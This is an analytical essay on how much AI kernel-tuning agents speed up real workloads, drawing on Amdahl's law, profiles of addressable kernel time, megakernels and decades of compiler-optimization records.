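| MTIA v3 | 4.71 |

These kernels suit only a narrow range of inputs. On a much larger convolution that Meta had not targeted, the H100 kernel ran at half the speed of the PyTorch workaround. Meta's software switches back to the standard library in such cases.

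Sometimes the main benefit comes from writing a kernel where none existed. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for one data preparation step, Meta may have to run that step on separate CPU servers. In one such arrangement, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 when the client prepared the data itself. Network traffic between the servers accounted for 10 to 20 milliseconds of the delay. An ordinary kernel benchmark would not measure this delay, since there is no old kernel to time.

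In production, KernelEvolve raised inference throughput by more than 60% for an advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs, even though the model already used PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries. That cuts the GPU time per request by at least 37%. On Meta's MTIA chips, it raised another model's training throughput by more than 25%. Meta says work that once took experts weeks now takes hours. But the throughput gains are for two models out of more than 1,500, and the average gain could be much smaller.

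Zhang and colleagues report that agents made kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast on AMD's MI350X. Whole training runs were up to 1.5 times as fast as runs using code carried over directly from NVIDIA, but that speedup also includes the effects of larger batches and changes to the models.

### Scientific code and uncommon chips

Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, had slow code in a model that predicts the forces between atoms. The main bottleneck was Ewald summation, a method for adding up long-range forces. The PyTorch code did this with simple loops, which leave most of a GPU idle.

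Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that generates many versions of a program and refines the best. *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* (Sanu and Nawalgaria, 2026) reports that the agent replaced loops with batches of matrix multiplications, which made both training and inference about four times as fast. The new code had to pass tests of scientific accuracy, including simulations of disordered water.

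AlphaEvolve rewrote the PyTorch program to use fast kernels that already existed. Schrödinger plans to try custom GPU kernels next, which may bring further gains. The result shows that even a specialist company with three decades of experience in scientific software can have important code that takes four times as long to run as necessary.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists other commercial cases. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Substrate, a chip manufacturer, made its lithography simulations several times faster. Google sells the tool and chose which customers to feature, so these cases are weak evidence of typical results. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* provides broader evidence because its benchmark includes sparse matrices and scientific computing. Its agents achieved significant speedups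 on most of the kernels.

Gains on less common chips can be modest. Serrino reports an average improvement of about 24 to 25% across 250 KernelBench problems on Apple's M4, measured against the faster of ordinary and compiled PyTorch. One operation, average pooling, improved by 80% because the agent computed the averages with Apple's convolution code, which was better optimized. But an agent's own matrix multiplication for an NVIDIA GPU was much slower than the existing one. Serrino recommends agents for work that experts have no time to do.

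### A backlog that refills

An agent can clear a backlog of slow code only once, but people keep writing more. Suppose a research group's programs need 900 GPU-hours a year, and an agent makes all of them 1.5 times as fast, which cuts the total to 600 hours. If the group then stops using the agent and replaces half its code each year, the same work will take 750 hours the next year and 825 the year after. If the group has the agent tune each new program straight away, the work will stay at 600 hours. The agent then has something to do every year, but this only preserves the original gain.

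New kernel work arrives quickly at Meta. KernelEvolve reports more than 8,000 kernels in Triton, the company's most widely used kernel language, and 60% growth. New generations of hardware arrive every 12 to 18 months. Even at two weeks each, porting 1,000 kernels by hand would take about 40 engineer-years, so human experts would never catch up. If agents need only hours per kernel and can run in parallel, Meta could clear its backlog soon after each chip arrives, and most of the remaining work would come from new models.

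The supply of new models may grow too. In an earlier post, Meta (2026) describes an agent that proposes and tests changes to ranking models, and credits it with a fivefold increase in engineering output. But if the same agents tune each kernel as they write it, the backlog of slow code could shrink even as the number of kernels grows.

No published measurement compares the amount of existing slow code with the rate at which new slow code appears. Meta's 60% figure is based on the number of kernels, both good and bad, so it does not show how much GPU time the slow ones use.

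### How much computing is at stake?

Nobody has measured what share of the world's AI computing runs on untuned kernels. The available figures cover single organizations and don't separate poor kernels from other causes of waste.

Alibaba's inference traces suggest that less common operations take up a fairly small share of GPU time in language models. Among the 30 operations that Yang and colleagues selected, the top five used about 64% of GPU time and the top ten about 80%. Making the other 20 twice as fast would save about 10%. But these operations already have production kernels, and the selection leaves out rarer ones.

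*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) monitored 319 A100s on a university research cluster for ten days in 2024. Chemistry and chemical engineering reserved 61% of the GPU time, while computer science reserved 5%. Half of the single-GPU jobs kept less than 5% of the chip's streaming multiprocessors busy on average.

Poor kernels are only one possible reason for low GPU use. A job may be too small to fill a GPU or may spend much of its time waiting for data, and 2.8% of the reserved time went to jobs that never used their GPUs. The cluster's operators could recover much of this capacity without changing any kernels by running several jobs on each GPU, as Sheinberg and colleagues recommend.

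Small jobs can leave GPUs idle even within a language-model project. On the cluster that *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes, jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median GPU utilization of 98%, while jobs on one or two servers had medians of around 20%. Utilization measures how much the GPUs were in use, so a GPU running a slow kernel could still show close to 100%.

University clusters are also tiny compared with those of large companies. Meta trains recommenders on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs and has deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference. If the tail accounts for a large share of AI computing, most of the tail is probably in recommenders and other commercial systems. Companies like Meta already pay experts to tune their busiest kernels, so only part of that computing runs on neglected code.

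## How much does a faster kernel speed up a whole workload?

A faster kernel can save only the time that the kernel used to take. If a kernel takes 10% of a training run and an engineer makes it twice as fast, the run still takes 95% as long as before. In general, if a kernel takes a share *s* of the running time and becomes *σ* times as fast,

$$\text{time saved} = s\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{1 - s\,(1 - 1/\sigma)}$$

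However fast the kernel becomes, the time saved can't exceed *s*, the kernel's original share of the runtime. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who published the argument in 1967.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The agent had found a better way to divide the multiplication into tiles. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the kernel's share of training time:

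$$s = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 5.3\%$$

Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore save only 5.3% of the training time. Google presumably rounded the 1%, so the kernel's true share of training time could be about 3 to 8%.

A 1% saving is still worth a lot on a run that uses thousands of chips. But AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing worldwide. The scheduling change saved more than the kernel did, unless training Gemini takes more than 70% of Google's computing.

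Google has not published a larger figure since. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the 23% and 1% figures that December. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update calls AlphaEvolve a core part of its infrastructure and describes work on chip design, caches and databases, but gives no new number for Gemini's training time. Google may have made further gains without announcing them.

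### The addressable fraction

A kernel benchmark measures *σ* but not *s*. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) profiled seven workloads on A100s to measure *s*, sorting the kernels by type. They treated matrix multiplications from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, convolutions from its cuDNN library, and FlashAttention as already optimal. The addressable fraction is the share of running time spent in other kernels that an agent could plausibly improve, such as elementwise operations, normalization and embedding lookups (which fetch rows from large tables). Most of the remaining time went to copying and rearranging data.

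| Workload | "Already optimal" | Addressable | Expected saving | Speedup if addressable kernels took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B variant, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% | 1.10 |
| Qwen 14B, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% | 1.19 |
| Qwen 14B, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% | 1.20 |
| DLRM (recommender), training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50 (images), inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | not given | 1.86 |
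| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | not given | 2.24 |
| DLRM, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% | 2.39 |

The fraction is smallest for the largest language model, where four cuBLAS kernels take 82.8% of the time. In the Qwen training run, another 18.2% goes to updating the weights. That step has to move about 88 GB, which takes about 59 milliseconds at the A100's practical memory speed. It took 56 milliseconds, so a better kernel could hardly speed it up.

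The expected savings depend on how often agents write a faster kernel and how much faster it is. Agarwal and colleagues first tested GPT-5.6 on 60 single-operation problems from KernelBench. They dropped four because a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. On the other 56, the model wrote 51 correct kernels, and 22 were faster than the best PyTorch baseline, with a median speedup of 1.235.

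To check whether such results carry over to recommenders, they built DLRM-Bench, a set of 12 recommender problems. The generated kernels won on five, with a median speedup of 1.552. The largest gain was 6.9-fold, from a kernel that did eight table lookups at once and wrote the combined result directly. The expected saving for recommender inference is then

$$0.582 \times 0.417 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.552}\right) = 8.6\%$$

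This estimate spreads the successes evenly over the addressable time, but a single embedding kernel takes 37.4% of the whole workload. If an agent made that kernel 1.552 times as fast, the total saving would be about 16%. If the agent failed on it, the saving would be about 3%. The 8.6% is an average over quite different outcomes, and the success rate comes from only 12 problems.

The transformer rows in the table also use the success rate and speedup from the recommender benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues originally used KernelBench figures in their projections, with a 37% success rate and a speedup of 1.235. With those figures, the expected savings on transformers fall to 0.6–1.2%, which is closer to the realistic gain of roughly 1% given in the paper's abstract.

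A stronger agent that matched Amazon's 11.2-fold average speedup on all the addressable kernels here would save more, about 8% on the 70-billion-parameter model and 15% on Qwen inference. The expected savings will therefore go out of date as agents improve, but the addressable fractions should stay accurate for longer.

### Are the vendors' kernels already optimal?

The addressable fractions assume that nobody can improve the vendors' kernels. Agarwal and colleagues classed cuDNN as one of the optimal libraries, but their own tests give reason to doubt the assumption, because three of the 22 faster kernels were convolutions, which PyTorch normally runs through cuDNN.

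AlphaEvolve's results support the same conclusion. Besides the 23% gain on matrix multiplication, the agent sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. Google did not say how much this sped up a whole model. If attention took 10% of a model's running time, a 32.5% speedup would cut the total by about 2.5%.

Experts' newest attention kernels can be improved too. *ThunderMLA* (Spector, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel for generating text that ran 20 to 35% faster than FlashMLA, which DeepSeek had written for its own models. Much of the gain came from simple changes to how the kernel schedules its work.

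Plain matrix multiplication on an established chip has less room for improvement. In Jaber and Jaber's H100 test, a kernel at the chip's practical limit would have run only 5 to 12% faster than NVIDIA's library.

But even a gain that small matters when the kernels take 86% of the time. If cuBLAS and FlashAttention could be improved by a similar amount on the A100, the 70-billion-parameter model would run in 4 to 9% less time. The upper figure is about what removing every addressable kernel would save. Speeding up the "already optimal" kernels by 1.6% would match the 1.32% that Agarwal and colleagues expect from all the others.

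The assumption is much weaker on chips with immature libraries, as DeepSeek V4's hundredfold speedup on AMD's MI355X shows. If all of that gain came from better kernels, then by Amdahl's law the slow code had been taking at least 99% of the running time. TPU software for outside customers is also unfinished. SemiAnalysis expects it to mature quickly but lists speculative decoding and several other serving features as still to come.

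The A100 came out in 2020, so its libraries had six years to improve before Agarwal and colleagues' study. On a new chip in its first months, the same model would probably spend far more time in kernels worth tuning.

### Time between kernels

Agarwal and colleagues' categories cover only the time when a GPU is running a kernel. GPUs also wait for each other and sit idle between kernels, which partly explains the low utilization that Fu cites.

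When several GPUs share a model, they have to exchange intermediate results. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) explains that conventional software makes every GPU wait until all of them are ready, which can leave their SMs idle much of the time. Training runs also stop to save their progress and recover from failures. According to The Decoder, Google aims to have its TPUs training about 97% of the time, so it expects these interruptions to take up about 3%. That target doesn't cover time lost to communication during training.

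Gaps between kernels matter most when a model generates text for one user, because each kernel then does very little work. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) measured a launch overhead of 2.1 microseconds for an almost empty kernel on an H100. CUDA graphs, which record a series of launches and replay it, cut this to 1.3 microseconds. A kernel normally can't start until every SM has finished the previous one, and then it has to wait for its data to arrive from memory.

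The paper works through an example with Llama-1B, a small language model whose weights occupy 2.48 GB. An H100 can read them in 740 microseconds, which would allow about 1,350 tokens per second. But the model has 16 layers with seven kernels each, and at 5 microseconds of delay per kernel, the delays add 560 microseconds:

$$\frac{1}{740\ \mu\text{s} + 112 \times 5\ \mu\text{s}} \approx 770 \text{ tokens per second}$$

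In this example, the model runs at only 57% of the memory limit even if every kernel reads its weights at full speed.

Faster memory widens the gap between a model's actual speed and the limit set by memory bandwidth. A B200 could read the same weights in 310 microseconds. If the delays stayed the same, the model would produce about 1,150 tokens per second, only 36% of the new limit. The chip's memory would be 2.4 times as fast, but the model would run only 1.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis reports that GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, while the delay in reaching memory has not improved. The gap can therefore grow with new chips even if engineers retune every kernel.

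GLM-5, a much larger model, shows how wide the gap can get. In NVFP4, it reads about 21 GB of weights to produce each token. Eight B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s, so SemiAnalysis calculates their limit for one user as

$$\frac{64\ \text{TB/s}}{21\ \text{GB}} \approx 3{,}047 \text{ tokens per second}$$

The limit of 3,047 tokens per second assumes no speculative decoding, which could raise it. The fastest result from conventional serving software in SemiAnalysis's data was 256 tokens per second, about 8% of the limit. To reach the limit, the software would have to generate each token in 328 microseconds. But conventional software launches thousands of kernels per token, and at 1.3 microseconds per launch, a thousand launches would take about four times that long.

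### One kernel for a whole model

Engineers can remove most of these gaps by merging all of a model's operations into one kernel, often called a megakernel. It starts once per token, or once per answer, and stays on the GPU. Each SM works through a list of small tasks, such as computing one tile of a matrix multiplication. Each finished task increments a counter in memory, and any task that needs its result waits until the counter reaches a set value.

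This lets work from different operations overlap. An SM can start fetching the weights for its next task before the current one ends, because the weights don't depend on earlier results. To make room, Spector and Juravsky's kernel divides most of each SM's shared memory into 13 pages and passes each page to the next task as soon as it is free. Their kernel for Llama-1B used 78% of an H100's memory bandwidth, compared with at most 50% for vLLM and SGLang.

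Merging the kernels still leaves some delays. In one 600-microsecond pass on a B200, the merged kernel spent 250 microseconds storing intermediate results, checking they were ready and loading them again, compared with 30 microseconds waiting for weights.

Larger batches leave less idle time to recover. The same team's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a merged kernel for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. The kernel sends data between GPUs while the Tensor Cores work on other tasks, and its total throughput was 22% higher than SGLang's. With 8,192 sequences at once, assigning tasks to SMs in a fixed rotation, instead of letting free SMs take them from a shared list, lowered speed by 14%. With 1,024 sequences, the shared list made the kernel slightly slower.

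In *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026), the AI company Cohere tested a merged kernel in a full server for its own model. For one user on an H100, the kernel raised speed from 185 tokens per second with vLLM to 292, or from 39% to 62% of the maximum speed that memory allows. When run separately, Cohere's matrix multiplication and attention code was only as fast as cuBLAS and FlashAttention-3, so most of the improvement probably came from removing idle time. With real requests and up to eight users, the generation speedup fell to between 1.25 and 1.41 times. The server still processes prompts with ordinary kernels, and generation stops while it does so.

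Merging kernels used to require experts to write a new kernel for each model. *MPK* (2026) describes a compiler that merges them automatically. *Fleet* (2026) reports that the compiler's speedups over SGLang and vLLM range from 1.0x to 1.7x, so some workloads gained nothing.

| Merged kernel | Setting | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | One H100, one user | SGLang | over 1.5 |
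| Llama 70B | Eight H100s, many users | SGLang | 1.22 |
| North Mini Code | One H100, one user | vLLM | 1.58 |
| MPK | A100 and H100 | SGLang and vLLM | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| TileRT, GLM-5 in FP8 | Eight B200s, one user | Best conventional FP8 result | 3.6 |

TileRT, the fastest system, reached 494 tokens per second with short prompts. GLM-5 reads about 42 GB per token in FP8, which limits eight B200s to about 1,520 tokens per second, so TileRT reached about a third of the limit. TileRT serves one request at a time on each server. With longer prompts, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, while a conventional system serving 12 requests at once processed 240.

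### Do the kernels have to be merged?

Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding GPU Megakernels* that software can recover much of the lost time without merging kernels. They split the merged Llama-1B kernel into separate kernels that ran the same code on an H100. With ordinary CUDA graphs, the GPU was idle for about a microsecond at each of 80 boundaries, and each token took 98 microseconds longer than with the merged kernel. They then used an NVIDIA feature that lets a kernel start up and load weights before the previous one finishes. This made the separate kernels 5.7% faster than the merged one.

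That comparison uses a corrected version of the merged kernel. The original signalled that results were ready without ensuring that other SMs would see the new data, and a test of the same signalling method sometimes read old values. The correction made the merged kernel nearly 10% slower, so part of the original's speed came from skipping a necessary step. The separate kernels were 3.4% slower than the original. Cohere's code includes instructions meant to prevent this error.

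Overlapping communication with arithmetic can also make the work slower. Qiang and colleagues tested a kernel that combines matrix multiplication with the exchange of results between eight H100s. Across 48 combinations of operation and batch size, the combined kernel was more than 1% faster in 11 cases and more than 1% slower in 31. In one case, the multiplication had 128 tiles, which fit on an H100's 132 SMs in one round. Reserving 16 SMs for communication forced a second round and raised the multiplication time from 4.9 to 7.2 microseconds, an increase greater than the time saved by overlapping.

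Kernel agents could take on this scheduling work, but it is harder to automate than tuning a single operation. Cohere found that changing only the order of tasks could slow its kernel by up to 19%, and could not fully explain why one order was faster than another. SemiAnalysis reports that coding agents speed up tuning within known templates for TileRT, but that new designs still need expert judgment. Agents also rely on profiles to decide what to change, and ordinary profiles no longer show how long each operation takes once everything is merged into one kernel.

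## What has automated compiler optimization returned over the decades?

Compilers have been making programs faster automatically since the 1950s, a longer record than any other kind of automated performance work has. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine instructions and also rearranges it to run faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop if its result never changes.

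### Proebsting's law

In 1998, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a gloomy counterpart to Moore's law: compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He needed only two numbers. A program compiled with optimization switched on runs perhaps four times as fast as the same program with it switched off, and compiler research had been under way for roughly 36 years. If the gain built up steadily, the yearly factor is

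$$4^{1/36} = 2^{1/18} \approx 1.039$$

or about 4% a year. Hardware was then improving by about 60% a year, according to Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*. Proebsting concluded that language researchers should perhaps work on programmers' productivity instead. *Yannis's Law*, which proposes that this productivity doubles every six years, treats Proebsting's law as a provocation more than a prediction.

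The calculation measures the total gain and assumes that it grew steadily. The experiment would give the same answer if compilers had achieved the whole factor of four in their first decade and nothing afterwards.

Kevin Scott, at the University of Virginia, ran the experiment on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation with SPEC95, a standard set of test programs. Optimization made eight integer programs 3.3 times as fast on average, and nine floating-point programs, mostly scientific, 8.1 times as fast. Two of the nine became about 17 times as fast, and without them the floating-point average would be 5.6 times. Scott spread the gains over the 45 years since 1955, which gives 2.8% a year for integer programs and 4.9% for floating-point ones.

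Scott admits that his baseline was already partly optimized, so the test understates what compilers had achieved. Even with optimization off, the C compiler tidied up short runs of instructions and chose among instructions by cost. But he argues that both techniques date from the 1950s and 1960s, and that the yearly rate stays low even if useful research began only in the mid-1960s. Other choices may have inflated the ratios. The optimized times were the manufacturer's best published results, with settings chosen for each program, and the unoptimized floating-point code came from a different compiler, GNU Fortran.

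### Newer compilers against older ones

Comparing successive versions of one compiler shows whether optimization keeps producing gains. *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* analyses Vladimir Makarow's measurements of nine releases of GCC, a widely used free compiler, from 2003 to 2010. The releases came roughly a year apart, and all nine compiled the same SPEC2000 programs for the same Pentium 4. Integer programs gained about 0.6% per release in 32-bit code. In 64-bit code, which Makarow tested only with the last six releases, the gain was 1.4% per release. A small group of floating-point programs in 32-bit code gained about 12% per release, though with a wide margin of error.

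The analysis suggests that GCC's developers had already tuned it for these well-known programs or implemented all the optimizations worth having. The standard settings also left many optimizations unused. The more common of the two tested switched on only 91 of 174 options. The post cites research in which an automated search for better combinations of options gained up to 13%, more than twice the roughly 5% that 32-bit integer programs gained from the first of the nine releases to the last.

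In a blog post also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, Arseny Kapoulkine (2022) compared two versions of LLVM, another major compiler system, released in 2010 and 2020. He used each to compile a library that processes 3D models and ran the results on the same computer. Proebsting's law predicts that code from the newer version would run about 1.5 times as fast. Across the 12 algorithms he timed at the usual optimization setting, it ran 1.13 times as fast on average, and two algorithms ran slightly slower. Compiling took 2.2 times as long with the newer version.

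| Test | Comparison | Gain | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's estimate | Optimization on or off, 36 years | 4 | 3.9% a year |
| Scott, integer programs | Optimization on or off, 45 years | 3.3 | 2.8% a year |
| Scott, floating-point programs | Optimization on or off, 45 years | 8.1 | 4.9% a year |
| GCC, integer programs | Releases from 2003 to 2010 | | 0.6 to 1.4% per release |
| Kapoulkine | LLVM in 2010 and 2020 | 1.13 | 1.2% a year |

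Kapoulkine suggests changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing. He calls his test unscientific, and he had already tuned the library by hand, which left the compiler less to improve. Still, his rate is similar to the one from the GCC analysis, which used a different compiler and different programs. Both rates are well below the long-run averages, as one would expect if most of the gain came early.

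### What a fixed computer leaves out

One reader of the GCC analysis objected that Makarow had put the newer releases at a disadvantage by making them generate code for an old chip. Later compilers might have done much better with newer vector instructions and memory systems. Kapoulkine used a newer computer, but the settings he lists don't tell the compiler to use the newest instructions, so his test also leaves out any gains from them.

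These tests therefore leave out the work of supporting each new processor, which is the main source of recurring gains in the dispute over kernels. FlashAttention-2, for example, had little left to gain on the A100, but the same code left two-thirds of the H100's peak unused, which a test confined to the A100 would have missed.

The omission probably matters less for ordinary processors than for GPUs. A program compiled for a Pentium 4 still runs unchanged on a current PC, and usually runs faster, while FlashAttention-3 does not run on a B200.

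The law also leaves out what programmers do with a better compiler. John Regehr's *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, a reply to Daniel J. Bernstein's talk "The death of optimizing compilers", points out that most new software uses high-level languages, which depend on the optimizer to remove their layers of abstraction. If programmers use a compiler's gains to write simpler code, the programs may run no faster, yet the compiler has saved a lot of work. Scott reports a related reply from Bill Pugh, who said that nobody would give up a 3.3-fold speedup, and that optimization research remains worthwhile when it lets people use high-level features efficiently.

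Bernstein argued that programs spend nearly all their time in a small amount of code worth tuning by hand, and that the rest isn't worth optimizing. Regehr replied that people who can tune code by hand are scarce and expensive, while the work of a few thousand compiler engineers benefits almost everyone. A commenter with ten years' experience of game engines added that large systems eventually improve only through a hundred separate gains of 1%. Those gains compound to a factor of 2.7, so small gains like the one AlphaEvolve made for Gemini can add up if someone keeps finding them.

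### Optimizations with too few users

The low rate is partly due to economics. *Language Optimisations vs Domain-Specific Optimisations* (2005) quotes Arch Robison's paper *The Impact of Economics on Compiler Optimization*, which compares optimizations to poetry because "more are written than are actually published in commercial compilers". Many good optimizations help too few programs to repay the cost of building them into a general compiler, and writing a custom compiler for those programs would cost too much.

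If Robison is right, the record shows what compiler companies found worth selling, which may be far less than what is technically possible. One of Regehr's commenters gives an example in which hand rewrites from a 1982 book on efficient programming made a program 2.7 times as fast as the original compiled with GCC 5.2 at a high optimization setting. Further work in assembly language then doubled its speed.

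Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, a short Python program that multiplies two matrices. The program took seven hours and used 0.0006% of the computer's peak performance, according to PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law*. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times as fast, and a version tailored to the machine's 18 cores and Intel instructions finished in 0.41 seconds. That final version was 62,806 times as fast as the Python program, according to David Mytton's *Paper notes*.

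A similar exercise in FastCode's *mxm demo*, a set of teaching slides, separates the compiler's contribution from the programmer's:

| Step | Made by | Seconds | Speedup | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain C | | 1,156 | | 0.01% |
| Reorder the loops | Programmer | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Switch on optimization | Compiler | 55 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Run loops in parallel | Programmer | 3.0 | 18 | 5.4% |
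| Divide the matrices into blocks | Programmer | 1.3 | 2.3 | 13% |
| Use vector instructions | Compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23% |
| Choose vector instructions by hand | Programmer | 0.39 | 1.8 | 42% |

The compiler's two steps together sped the code up by a factor of about 6, and the programmer's four by nearly 500. Switching on optimization gave a factor of 3.3, the same as Scott's average for integer programs. So even with a typical result from the compiler, almost all of the available speedup came from the programmer.

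But the programmer could make this gain only once. The final version already runs at 42% of the machine's peak, so it can become at most 2.4 times faster there. It also takes about as long as Intel's library (0.41 seconds), so anyone who had called the library from the start would have gained almost nothing from this work. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains of this kind to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

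### A language model as the compiler

Kernel agents are more like Leiserson's programmers than like a conventional compiler, because they can spend hours on one program and use tricks that work nowhere else. A compiler normally has to finish in seconds. *compilers should have a superoptimize flag* argues that this limit makes little sense for a kernel such as attention, which runs for so many GPU-hours that even a slight speedup would justify an hour of compiling.

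*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on part of a compiler's job. Triton's compiler normally turns a kernel into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, and decides how to move data and which instructions to use. Here, GPT-6 Astra wrote the PTX instead. A test program checked and timed each version, and the model used the results and a hardware profile to plan its next changes. The model had to keep the original kernel's inputs, outputs and launch settings. The baseline was Triton's own output, with settings tuned by search on each chip.

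| Kernel | Chip | Speed relative to Triton |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and three similar operations | L40S, H100, B200 | within about 1% |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | L40S and B200 | about 1.0 |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | H100 | 0.83 |
| Matrix multiplication, FP8 | H100 | 1.61 |
| Softmax | L40S, H100, B200 | 1.08 to 1.29 |
| Convolution | L40S, H100, B200 | 1.17 to 2.23 |
| FlashAttention | B200 | 1.37 |
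| BitDelta | B200 | 3.34 |

Where Triton was already good, the model mostly matched it, and only recently. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed and GPT-5.5 reached 0.87. Some of the larger gains also depend on luck. The best kernels from five separate FlashAttention runs ranged from 1.08 to 1.37 times Triton's speed and averaged 1.24.

BitDelta is the kind of case Robison had in mind. Its weights are single bits, each standing for plus or minus one. Triton unpacks each bit, calculates its value, converts that to a 16-bit number and stores it in shared memory for the Tensor Cores. The model's version starts with a pair of ready-made 16-bit numbers, flips their signs according to the weight bits, and puts them straight into tensor memory. Few compiler teams would build an optimization for one-bit weights, but the model found one within a budget of about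 $15.

Much of the FP8 gain on the H100, by contrast, came from using matrix instructions four times as wide as Triton's and from pausing less often for synchronization. Triton's developers could probably make similar changes to their compiler, which would give every user much of the speedup and leave less for an agent to gain.

On the B200, FlashAttention-4 ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel, compared with 1.37 times for the model's best attempt. The tests used different Triton baselines, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that redesigning the whole kernel gained more speed than compiling an existing one well.

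The compiler record is a reasonable guide to how quickly gains fade when the program and chip stay the same. Amazon's search on the B200 followed a similar curve in weeks instead of decades. But the record is a poor basis for estimating how large the gains from agents can be, because Proebsting's 4% reflects optimizations that had to be general, quick to apply and useful to many customers, and agents can ignore all of those restrictions.

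Agents are restricted too, because someone has to check each result. Compilers also have bugs, but they apply the same rules to every program, so fixing a rule fixes it for everyone. Costa and colleagues tried requiring a formal proof that each new kernel computes the same function as the original, assuming exact arithmetic without rounding. The proof tool did not cover many of the newest instructions, so the model had to avoid them. On the B200, its matrix multiplication fell from 1.03 times Triton's speed to 0.24, and its FlashAttention fell from 1.37 to 0.78.

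They then extended the tool, and it could check the unrestricted versions of 10 of the 12 common kernels and 6 of the 10 from recent papers. They do not claim that the extended tool is free of errors. Every new generation of instructions will require a similar extension, so new chips create work for the people who verify kernels as well as those who write them.

Costa and colleagues think language models may be most useful on new or poorly supported chips, where they could cost much less than building an optimizing compiler. At $15 each, 1,000 kernels would cost $15,000, about as much as 100 hours of an engineer's time at METR's rate. But the experiment used only NVIDIA GPUs that Triton already supported, so it doesn't show how well a model would do without a working compiler to compare against. The model also has to start a new search for each kernel, which a compiler can translate in milliseconds.

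## Do recurring gains compound, or only shorten a delay?

Retuning kernels for every new chip can bring a gain each time without making speed grow faster in the long run. Economists who study national income draw the same distinction between level effects and growth effects.

### Level and growth effects

In Robert Solow's 1956 model of economic growth, a country that saves more of its income can build more machines, so each worker produces more. But each extra machine adds less than the one before, and a larger stock of machines costs more to replace. Eventually the extra saving does no more than maintain the larger stock, and income per worker settles on the path

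$$y(t) = A(t)\left(\frac{s}{n+g+\delta}\right)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, which grows at rate *g*, and *s* is the share of income saved. The workforce grows at rate *n*, machines wear out at rate *δ*, and *α* is capital's share of income. If *α* is one third, the exponent is one half, so doubling the saving rate eventually makes the country 41% richer than it would have been. Growth speeds up on the way there and then returns to *g*.

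Robert Lucas called the two outcomes level effects and growth effects in a 1988 paper. A level effect raises a country's whole income path, while a growth effect makes the path steeper. Doubling the saving rate has a level effect, and the country keeps the extra income only while it keeps saving at the higher rate. In Lucas's model, spending more time on learning has a growth effect, because new skills build on old ones without diminishing returns. Similarly, for kernel tuning to have a growth effect of its own, tuning code for one chip would have to raise the performance limit on the next chip, not just bring today's code closer to today's limit.

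### A simple model of the lag

A small model shows how much a shorter optimization lag could be worth. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a new chip arrives every 24 months with twice the peak speed of the last, and everyone switches to it at once. Software uses 40% of the peak on release day and approaches 80% as engineers tune it. After *a* months, utilization is

$$u(a) = 0.8 - 0.4\,e^{-a/\tau}$$

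The time constant *τ* sets the pace of tuning. At 12 months, utilization rises from 40% to 65% after one year and 75% after two. At one month, it reaches 65% after a single month. Averaging over the chip's 24 months gives

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{24}\int_0^{24} u(a)\,da = 0.8 - 0.4\,\frac{\tau}{24}\left(1 - e^{-24/\tau}\right)$$

Multiplying this average by each chip's peak gives the useful speed:

| Time constant | Average utilization | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
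|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 63% | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1 month | 78% | 0.78 | 1.57 | 3.13 |

Fast tuning yields 25% more useful computation on every chip. Since peak speed doubles every 24 months, this is equivalent to being about 7.7 months (24 × log₂(1.25)) ahead on the hardware trend. But both rows double with each chip, so the gain stays at 25% and doesn't compound. Cutting the time constant from one month to zero would add only another 2%.

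A company that starts using agents when chip 2 arrives sees its speed rise from 0.63 to 1.57, or 2.5-fold. With chip 3, its speed only doubles. The company then has to keep using agents, or its speed will fall back to the slower row with the next chip.

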